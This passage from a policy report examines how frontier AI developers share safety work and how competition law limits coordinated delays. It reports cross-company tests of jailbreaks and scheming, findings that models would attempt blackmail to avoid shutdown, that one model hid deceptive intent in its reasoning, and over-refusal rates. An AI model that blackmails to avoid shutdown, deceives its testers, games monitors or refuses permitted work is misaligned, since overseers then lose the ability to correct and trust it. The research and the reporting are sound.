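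Insurance could provide some of the missing pressure, as it did in nuclear power, but insurers would need something like INPO's grades to set their prices. The body that produced the grades would also have to be independent. The commission advised the oil industry not to put a safety institute under the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, because API safety standards had come to reflect what almost every company could already meet. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported that the API was already creating its own safety programme. Later that year, the API opened a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

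## What AI developers have shared with one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body for frontier AI developers, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Unlike the American Petroleum Institute, it has a policy against lobbying, but its members still control it, since each holds one of its six board seats. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $3 million for the 2025 financial year, far below SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

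Companies have also shared safety work outside the Forum by testing each other's models, writing papers together and releasing free tools. Most of this would have given a rival very little advantage, but that may be because the companies chose carefully what to share.

### The Forum's private channel

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to warn one another about dangers, but only serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the information they share must fit one of three categories. The Forum does not report what rivals gained, so the last column below is an estimate.

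| Category | Examples | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), tampering with training data | Free test cases, and knowledge of the sender's weak points |
| Threats | People trying to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods | Better security, but little about how to build a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help make a weapon, attack computer systems or act on its own | An early idea of how good the sender's next model is |

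Information about capabilities of concern is the most commercially sensitive. If a company warns others that its unreleased model can find software flaws unaided, it also tells them roughly how good the model is at programming. In the models of AI races described earlier, such knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum describes only in outline how companies pass information to one another. Before the agreement, it arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about findings that a member was publishing, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic. Under the agreement, members can exchange information confidentially through a system that the Forum built to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum also tries to bring together the teams working on each risk. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident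 Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine things that recipients may do with the information, such as improving their safeguards, testing their models or preparing for incidents.

Suppose Meta discovers that people can get instructions for making a nerve agent from an AI model by disguising the request as a chemistry exam. It could send the prompts to Microsoft, whose engineers could test their own models with them, build a filter that recognises them and write examples of good refusals for training. Using the prompts to improve a chemistry assistant would break the agreement, but this would be hard to detect because nobody outside Microsoft sees what its engineers do with them. Even then, Meta would lose very little, since a list of trick questions contains few useful answers.

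The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information in all three categories. Its examples include security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on how models should answer requests that could come from either a scientist or an attacker.

The jailbreak collections are probably useful, because a prompt that gets past one company's model often gets past another's. But none of the examples shows a company revealing what an unreleased model can do. The May brief calls the first year's results promising and mentions "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but doesn't describe them.

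Outsiders can check almost none of this. Neither document gives the number of items, the companies that sent them, or any flaw fixed as a result, so the public cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some only receive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already called the details of implementation and use "unclear", and the later updates only partly clarify them. INPO also kept its reports on nuclear plants secret, but a regulator could close a plant that ignored them, whereas the Forum has no such regulator behind it.

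The weeks before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face would be a good test of the channel. The Forum argued in its May brief that voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warnings better than formal reporting does, so OpenAI's early monitoring alert might have been useful to share with other members. Because the channel is confidential, outsiders would not normally learn whether OpenAI shared it.

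The agreement also leaves out many companies whose models could cause harm. The members were still the same six in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's testimony to Congress. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Canadian company Cohere and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members. To join, a company has to show that it can build or run frontier models and has a track record of safety. The safety requirement may reassure members that a newcomer will handle sensitive information properly, but it also excludes capable but careless companies, which probably need the warnings most. In February 2026 the Forum said it meant to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

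### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers instead of passing information between companies. The four founding members and four philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023. The annual report gives the fund's size as $12 million, or about 0.02% of the $54 billion that four large developers were assumed to spend on research in 2025.

The fund has made two main rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in late 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second group came from over 100 proposals. If the $12 million figure is right, less than $3 million remains, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. Neither document mentions new contributions.

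The Meridian Institute, an independent body, originally ran the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. As a result, an organisation that the developers control now manages grants for research on the dangers of their own products. The funded research doesn't seem especially easy on the developers, though. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people using it.

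Another grant helped to produce the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions, with photographs, about solving practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. It checks whether a model could help someone do dangerous experiments. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025 it was waiting for a review of whether publishing them would help attackers.

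Companies give away almost nothing through the fund, because outsiders do the work and no member gets an exclusive right to the results. This resembles the SNP Consortium, although some of the AI tests are too dangerous to publish. A rival could profit mainly by using a test as a training target. For example, it could train its model to do well on questions like those in the virology test, because biologists would pay for a model that solves laboratory problems. But any developer with access to the test could do the same, including the ones that paid for it.

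### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on sale. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the companies left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it.

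Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that work outside the model, such as filters that block a dangerous answer before the user sees it, because they would have interrupted the tests. The models' training to refuse stayed in place. OpenAI (2025) ran all its tests on Claude through the public interface that programmers use, so it never had the model's weights.

| OpenAI's test | How it worked | Result |
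|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often |
| Answering factual questions without the web | The model can answer or decline | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; OpenAI's models gave more right answers and many more wrong ones |
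| Scheming | 13 situations that tempt the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

In one of the scheming tests, the model has to tidy up a program that measures a success rate, and is given information that its research will lose funding if the rate is too high. The testers check whether it plants bugs to lower the rate. OpenAI had designed almost all of these situations to be hard for its own smaller models, so they may not have been equally hard for Claude.

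The jailbreak scores also need some care because an AI system graded the answers. When OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they found that most of the small gap between Claude and OpenAI's best models came from grading mistakes. They also found a real weakness in the Claude models, which were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful question if the user asked how people had done such things in the past.

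Anthropic relied more on automated auditors. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, one auditing agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with misuse, including planning terrorist attacks and developing biological weapons. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown if given a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity. o3 was the most likely to refuse when it shouldn't have, in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

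VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models which reason before answering were harder to misuse than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1. This finding is more convincing because the two competitors reached it in separate tests.

Limited access protected the companies' secrets, but it made the results less reliable. In some of its tests, Anthropic writes the start of a model's answer and checks how the model continues, which OpenAI's interface did not let outsiders do. Most of the other tests used a format that didn't suit OpenAI's models and may have disadvantaged its reasoning models. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, which could have introduced a bias in either direction.

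The exercise could have given a rival little that it couldn't have bought, since any paying customer could already question these models, though without the relaxed filters. Each company did learn about the other's weak points and got ideas for new tests. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's tests on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as going beyond the usual range of OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI's researchers also read Claude's written reasoning and found that Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying even when deceiving someone, whereas o3 was often open about its plans. This finding would help someone build a monitor for Claude but would hardly help them train a stronger model.

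There is little evidence that the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched in early August, flattered users less, invented fewer facts and was more resistant to misuse. But OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as confirming priorities it already had, and GPT-5 came out too soon after the tests for them to have influenced its training much. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic look into how often Claude declines factual questions, and it is unclear whether Anthropic did. The exercise may have helped the two companies check their tests more than it helped them improve their models.

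### Joint papers and free tools

In mid-2025, researchers from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a joint paper on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. They argued that this is an effective way to notice scheming but a fragile one, because future models might stop writing their reasoning in a form people can follow. The Forum published a brief on the subject in January 2026.

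The paper gives rivals no training secrets, and its authors' employers gain if others follow its advice. But if unreadable reasoning later turned out to be faster or cheaper, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

Some joint work needs no access to a rival's systems. Participants in a research programme at Anthropic worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, to study model specifications, the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave. They generated more than 300,000 situations in which two principles, such as honesty and kindness, conflict, and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models often responded very differently, and the researchers found contradictions and gaps in the specification they examined. Any company can use the method to improve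 its own specification.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also write guidance together. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* listed 18 short briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as securing AI agents, measuring the computing power used in training and arranging outside assessments. Anyone can read them, including companies outside the Forum. They mostly describe good practice in general terms, which makes them safe to share but unlikely to save an experienced developer much work.

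Anthropic has gone further by releasing a working tool, Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for another model, much as Anthropic's auditors did in the joint exercise. A competitor that adopted Petri would save the engineering time needed to build something similar. It would also get better at finding faults in its own models, which is the purpose of the release, though finding them sooner may also let it launch products sooner.

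Rivals will not necessarily use a tool that a developer releases, but developers do use tests from outside the industry. OpenAI's jailbreak test came from academic research, and Meserole reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability. Knowledge also passes through organisations that work with more than one company. For example, Apollo Research designed the scheming tests with OpenAI and later received its grant from a fund that OpenAI's competitors had also paid into.

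Examples of developers relying on a direct competitor's safety tools are harder to find. The clearest case of rivals adopting shared safety work is still reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also turned out to have great commercial value.

### The talks disclosed in September 2026

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed safety talks with the two companies on 15 September and said they had been under way for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei called for companies to coordinate on 12 September. Lehane compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety.

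OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a joint standards body, and the reports don't mention any exchange of research. The companies probably learned little from the talks beyond one another's concerns. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. This could reveal much more than the talks did, because the testers would see models that competitors had not seen. None of the earlier sharing is known to have included such access.

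### Whether sharing has cost anyone

No published study appears to measure whether an AI developer has lost customers, revenue or a technical lead by sharing safety work. People who think sharing gives rivals little advantage have to rely on indirect evidence.

There is some fairly good evidence that sharing safety work has not badly hurt AI companies. Neither the Forum's agreement nor the joint evaluation required anyone to hand over model weights or training methods. The Forum's members have stayed in, and the Forum wants to extend its channel to others. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. If sharing had badly hurt a company, that company would probably have pulled out, as three members of SEMATECH did.

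However, a company might stay in the Forum for other reasons. Membership may help it look responsible, much as Responsible Care helped chemical companies, and the company gives up very little if it shares only what it can easily spare.

The companies' behaviour elsewhere suggests that they take leakage seriously. Shortly after the joint tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with the joint tests, and there is no sign that the tests leaked anything. But the cutoff does show that Anthropic considers even a model it sells to the public worth protecting from a rival's engineers. A competitor with the kind of access needed to look for dangerous behaviour can also study what the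 model does well.

Developers have also become more careful about what they publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as one reason. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months and made it harder for researchers to get others approved. Anthropic likewise redacted parts of METR's 2026 study to keep useful details from other developers.

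These limits apply mainly to capability research, but they affect safety research too. A researcher who wants to explain why a model became more honest may have to describe how the company trained it. If the company won't allow that, the paper may report that the method worked without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat it, so rivals learn less about safety as well as capability.

The companies have also limited their most open exchange to models that were already on sale. This greatly reduces the risk to the company, since customers and competitors can study a released model anyway. But it also reduces the benefit, because a warning is most useful before release, when other developers may be about to train a similar model and can still change their plans. When OpenAI began to suspect that its unreleased model Astra was a serious cyber risk, competitors with models at the same stage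 would have wanted to know how it found this out and what it did next, but those details might also have told them a good deal about Astra.

Losses may therefore have been low so far only because the companies have shared little of value. In the earlier example, sharing a method that lowered the chance of a rival's accident by one percentage point was worth $20 million to the company. Sharing a batch of old jailbreaks would cause almost no leakage, but if it lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it would be worth $200,000, and legal review could easily cost more than that.

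Reinforcement learning from human feedback supports this suspicion. Google's DeepMind helped develop the technique, and OpenAI's use of it in ChatGPT then put Google under heavy competitive pressure. This may be the closest thing to a visible competitive loss from shared safety work, but it is weak evidence because Google could have used the same published research to launch a chatbot first.

Some valuable safety work, however, can be shared without helping anyone build a better product. For example, one company could prevent a catastrophe by warning the others about a prompt that makes most models give accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The Forum's channel is well suited to such warnings. Members may have exchanged some, but the Forum's public reports are too vague to show whether they did.

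The losses would be difficult but not impossible to measure. Researchers could study SEMATECH through its members' share prices because it announced its technical progress on known dates. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so researchers have no dates to compare with prices. An independent reviewer with access to the channel could instead sample items and ask engineers at the receiving companies whether each one had fixed a safety problem, saved time on a product, or both. Even a few dozen answers would be better evidence than anyone outside the companies has now.

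## Competition law and the risk of collusion

Developers have a legal reason to be careful about sharing safety work, as well as a commercial one. Under American law, a company that agrees with competitors to fix prices or limit output can be fined up to $100 million, its managers can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and its customers can sue for three times their losses. A developer's lawyers have to consider these penalties whenever a safety researcher wants to call someone at a rival. Critics of the industry worry more that companies will use safety as an excuse to hold products back or keep new competitors out.

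### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se. A plaintiff has to prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the court will not consider why. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can then argue that it also improved competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have done as much good. Defendants win most of these cases, but a case can take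 years.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it, even if it hopes that competitors will follow. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their November training delays on the same day, but a plaintiff would need further evidence that the companies had agreed to them, because similar decisions made at the same time are not enough to prove an agreement.

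AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that customers have sued the four companies, claiming that they coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The report appeared nine days after Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate. The claim is unproven, but damages in such a case can be large. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $30 each, the damages would be $300 million, and tripling would raise them to $900 million.

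### Sharing a flaw, agreeing a test, agreeing a delay

Telling a competitor about a vulnerability carries little legal risk. Suppose Google warns OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on most models. The companies have not agreed on prices or output, each still decides what to do about the warning, and customers get safer products. A court would apply the rule of reason and very probably find no violation. The risk rises if the engineers also discuss when their next models will come out, because competitors can use that information to coordinate releases. Warnings about what an unreleased model can do carry more of this risk than warnings about jailbreaks.

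Agreeing on a common safety test is a little riskier. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, which help buyers compare products. But companies can use a standard to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court let stand an antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies. AI developers would face a similar legal risk if they wrote a test that their own models passed easily and then agreed not to work with anyone whose model failed.

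An agreement to delay a release is the riskiest of the three because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

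- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court might see a joint restriction anyway.
- If the companies sign a pausing agreement with one another, a court could find it illegal per se.

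Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement. A law requiring developers to stop at a given level of danger would largely avoid this problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other.

### Why safety may not be a defence

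Companies that agreed to a delay would argue that they did so to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from competing on price for a job, and the society argued that such competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger public safety. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so a profession could not escape the law by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field.

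Safety can still help a defendant if it makes competition work better. A trusted common test might persuade hospitals to buy AI systems they would otherwise avoid, and it would let them compare rival products. A court could count both benefits, but it is much less clear that it could count a lower risk of a terrorist attack, because most of the people protected would not be customers. Lowering that risk would reduce an externality, and the rule of reason has no obvious place for externalities.

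Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. The argument is reasonable, but no developer's lawyer would want to be the first to test it. The Court also has good reason to be strict, because companies can easily claim that a delay protects the public when it mainly protects them from competition. The American car makers in the 1969 case allegedly used an agreement that looked like joint research to delay pollution controls.

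### European rules

European Union law has a similar prohibition but gives companies more room to justify an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. Companies can in principle use this exemption to defend even an agreement to limit output, which an American court would condemn without hearing their reasons, but they would find it very hard to win.

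Competition law is more lenient toward joint research. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the EU considers such research most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. EU rules automatically exempt many research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. A project involving all the leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit and need its own justification.

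A 2021 case shows how European regulators distinguish legal cooperation between rivals from collusion. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had met for years to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. The European Commission did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank. But it found that they had also agreed on tank sizes, and so had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could similarly agree on a format for reporting incidents, but they would be in legal trouble if they agreed not to exceed a certain level of safety.

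### Whether the law deters useful sharing

People who want the law changed argue that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows. American companies lost one source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* explains that the guidelines set out how the agencies judged joint research and information exchange, and described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. Two frontier developers studying a safety method together would probably have qualified, but an industry-wide project might not have.

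The FTC and the Justice Department said that the guidelines had fallen behind changes in the law, but they have been slow to replace them. They asked for public comments in February 2026 and extended the deadline from April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, was among those asking for safe harbours for AI safety, meaning rules that make conduct lawful if it meets set conditions. No new guidelines appear to have come out by early December.

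The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, it also limits damages to actual loss, so the subscribers in the earlier example could recover $300 million instead of $900 million. But the statute does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay. It also suits formal projects better than urgent calls between engineers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

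The best evidence that the law deters cooperation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Suppose a foreign developer collects such answers through a thousand accounts under false names at each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company sees only part of the operation and may mistake it for ordinary use. If the three compared suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of questions, they would be much more likely to detect it.

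Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He also testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

This testimony deserves some weight, even though the Forum's members would benefit from legal protection. All of them lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a commercial reason to work together. If they still avoid the subject, the law is a more likely explanation than fear of leakage. Some possible countermeasures are also legally doubtful, such as jointly refusing to serve certain customers or jointly limiting access to the newest models. Companies would have to limit access together,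 because if three have equally good models and only two restrict access, a foreign developer can distil the third company's model.

The evidence is weaker for other safety work. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution, but they say so at off-the-record meetings. The article's writers also helped develop the bill they recommend. Forum members already exchange information about jailbreaks and security flaws, so current law evidently doesn't prevent that kind of sharing. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Commercial secrecy, which a change in the law would not remove, could also explain that choice.

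Competition law more plausibly gets in the way of cooperation with governments. A 2026 executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the US government 30 days to review new frontier models. A company might be willing to allow 90 days if its competitors did too, but not if they could release their models two months earlier. An agreement among them to allow 90 days would be an agreement to delay products, even though it might make everyone safer.

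### The case against an exemption

Officials and antitrust specialists have been skeptical of the companies' requests for protection. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, though Amodei had just called for an exemption. Ferguson doesn't seem to oppose clearer rules, since he dissented when the FTC withdrew the 2000 guidelines.

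His objection to the combination makes economic sense. If only the leading developers agreed to slow down, others could catch up and take their customers, which would limit how long the leaders could profit from the agreement. If the government also imposed rules that smaller companies could not afford to meet, the leaders could slow down and save money without losing their position.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In October, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, although they also propose a way to organise safety talks.

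The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and they also mostly opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that courts can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion, but that guidance from the agencies would help. Several respondents distrusted Congress to write a sensible exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against public safety. At least one respondent was open to an exemption.

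The poll quotes only a few anonymous experts, and the Chamber asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are less relevant to whether companies need protection when they exchange information about threats. Companies can also get some protection in existing ways. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The government could, for example, answer requests for opinions much faster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer requests about joint public health projects within seven days.

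Faster opinions and new guidelines would probably be enough to let companies share information about vulnerabilities and develop tests. They would do less to protect an agreed delay, because guidelines describe when federal agencies will sue and don't stop customers or state governments from suing. The dispute over an exemption is about these delays. Existing law gives companies little protection if they agree to one, and opponents of an exemption think that is right.

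### The 2026 bill

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and two members of the House introduced it there the same day. It would protect cooperation on six kinds of risk:

- A hostile state steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. The states covered are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
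- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, users or a government to monitor it, control it or switch it off.
- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
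- Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI in a way that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four states.

To address these risks, the bill would allow companies to exchange information and help, including software and staff, and to agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. Banks and Schiff have mostly promoted the bill as a defence against China, as in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. But allowing companies to agree on a delay would change the law much more than allowing them to compare suspicious accounts.

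Companies would have to share information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the activity could serve another purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. If Anthropic sent Google a description of an attack, for example, Google would have to take reasonable steps to keep the description from the team building a competing product.

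Companies planning a delay would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division beforehand, in writing, which risk they were addressing and what they intended to restrict. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. Because the notice would stay secret, customers and smaller competitors might not know about an agreement that affected them, which would make it harder to challenge one that went too far.

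To use the exemption if they were sued, the companies would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to improve safety. This requirement is a safeguard because mixed motives are common. Suppose three developers agreed to a two-month delay after a dangerous test result, and one of them had privately written that the delay would help it catch up. The plaintiffs would use that message to argue that safety was not its only purpose. The requirement also makes the exemption less reassuring to companies, since they could still spend years in court defending their motives.

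The government could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. But once companies had proved their purpose, the court would not weigh the safety benefit against the cost to customers, so a delay that slightly reduced a covered risk and cost customers billions could still qualify. A time limit, or a requirement that a delay last no longer than necessary, would solve much of this problem.

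The bill borrows from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but lawyers remained cautious, and Congress passed the law 20 months later. According to Just Security, the law did little to change what was legal but made it much clearer. That assessment doesn't measure how much extra sharing the law caused.

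| | 2015 cybersecurity law | 2026 AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Cyber threats and defences against them | The six kinds of AI risk |
| Agreed delays | Not covered | Covered, with notice to the government |
| Purpose | Cybersecurity | Exclusively AI security, which the companies must prove |
| Sharing expressly left unprotected | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs |
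| Status | Extended in February 2026 to the end of September | Introduced in July 2026 |

The omission of customer lists and future plans is understandable, because companies fighting distillation need to compare information about suspicious customers, and companies agreeing on a delay have to discuss what they planned to release. But competitors can also use that information to collude, so the bill relies heavily on the requirement of an exclusive purpose. The protection for sharing information also doesn't cover boycotts. Companies could clearly share information about a suspicious account, but if they all agreed to close it, they might need to rely on the part of the bill about limiting the use of AI and notify the government first.

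The bill has made little visible progress. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists no action in the House after the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it appears to have been dropped during later negotiations. The Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in mid-November whether companies needed an exemption, so Congress had evidently not created one by then.

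The 2015 law also needed another extension to continue past September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It covers only part of the problem, because an attempt to steal a model's weights fits its definition of a cyber threat much better than a model's deception of its testers does.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now have a more detailed plan for the standards body they have been discussing. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to reports relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Its name is tentative. In September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in early December it still appeared to be at the planning stage.

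The new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but the law requires firms that deal with the public to join, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies reportedly wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without such oversight, the new body would resemble FINRA much less than its founders intended, and it is unclear how it would enforce its standards.

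Government oversight also matters under antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their telephone links with two Texas brokerage firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them closely. A private AI authority that told customers or members to avoid a developer would be closer to the 1963 case.

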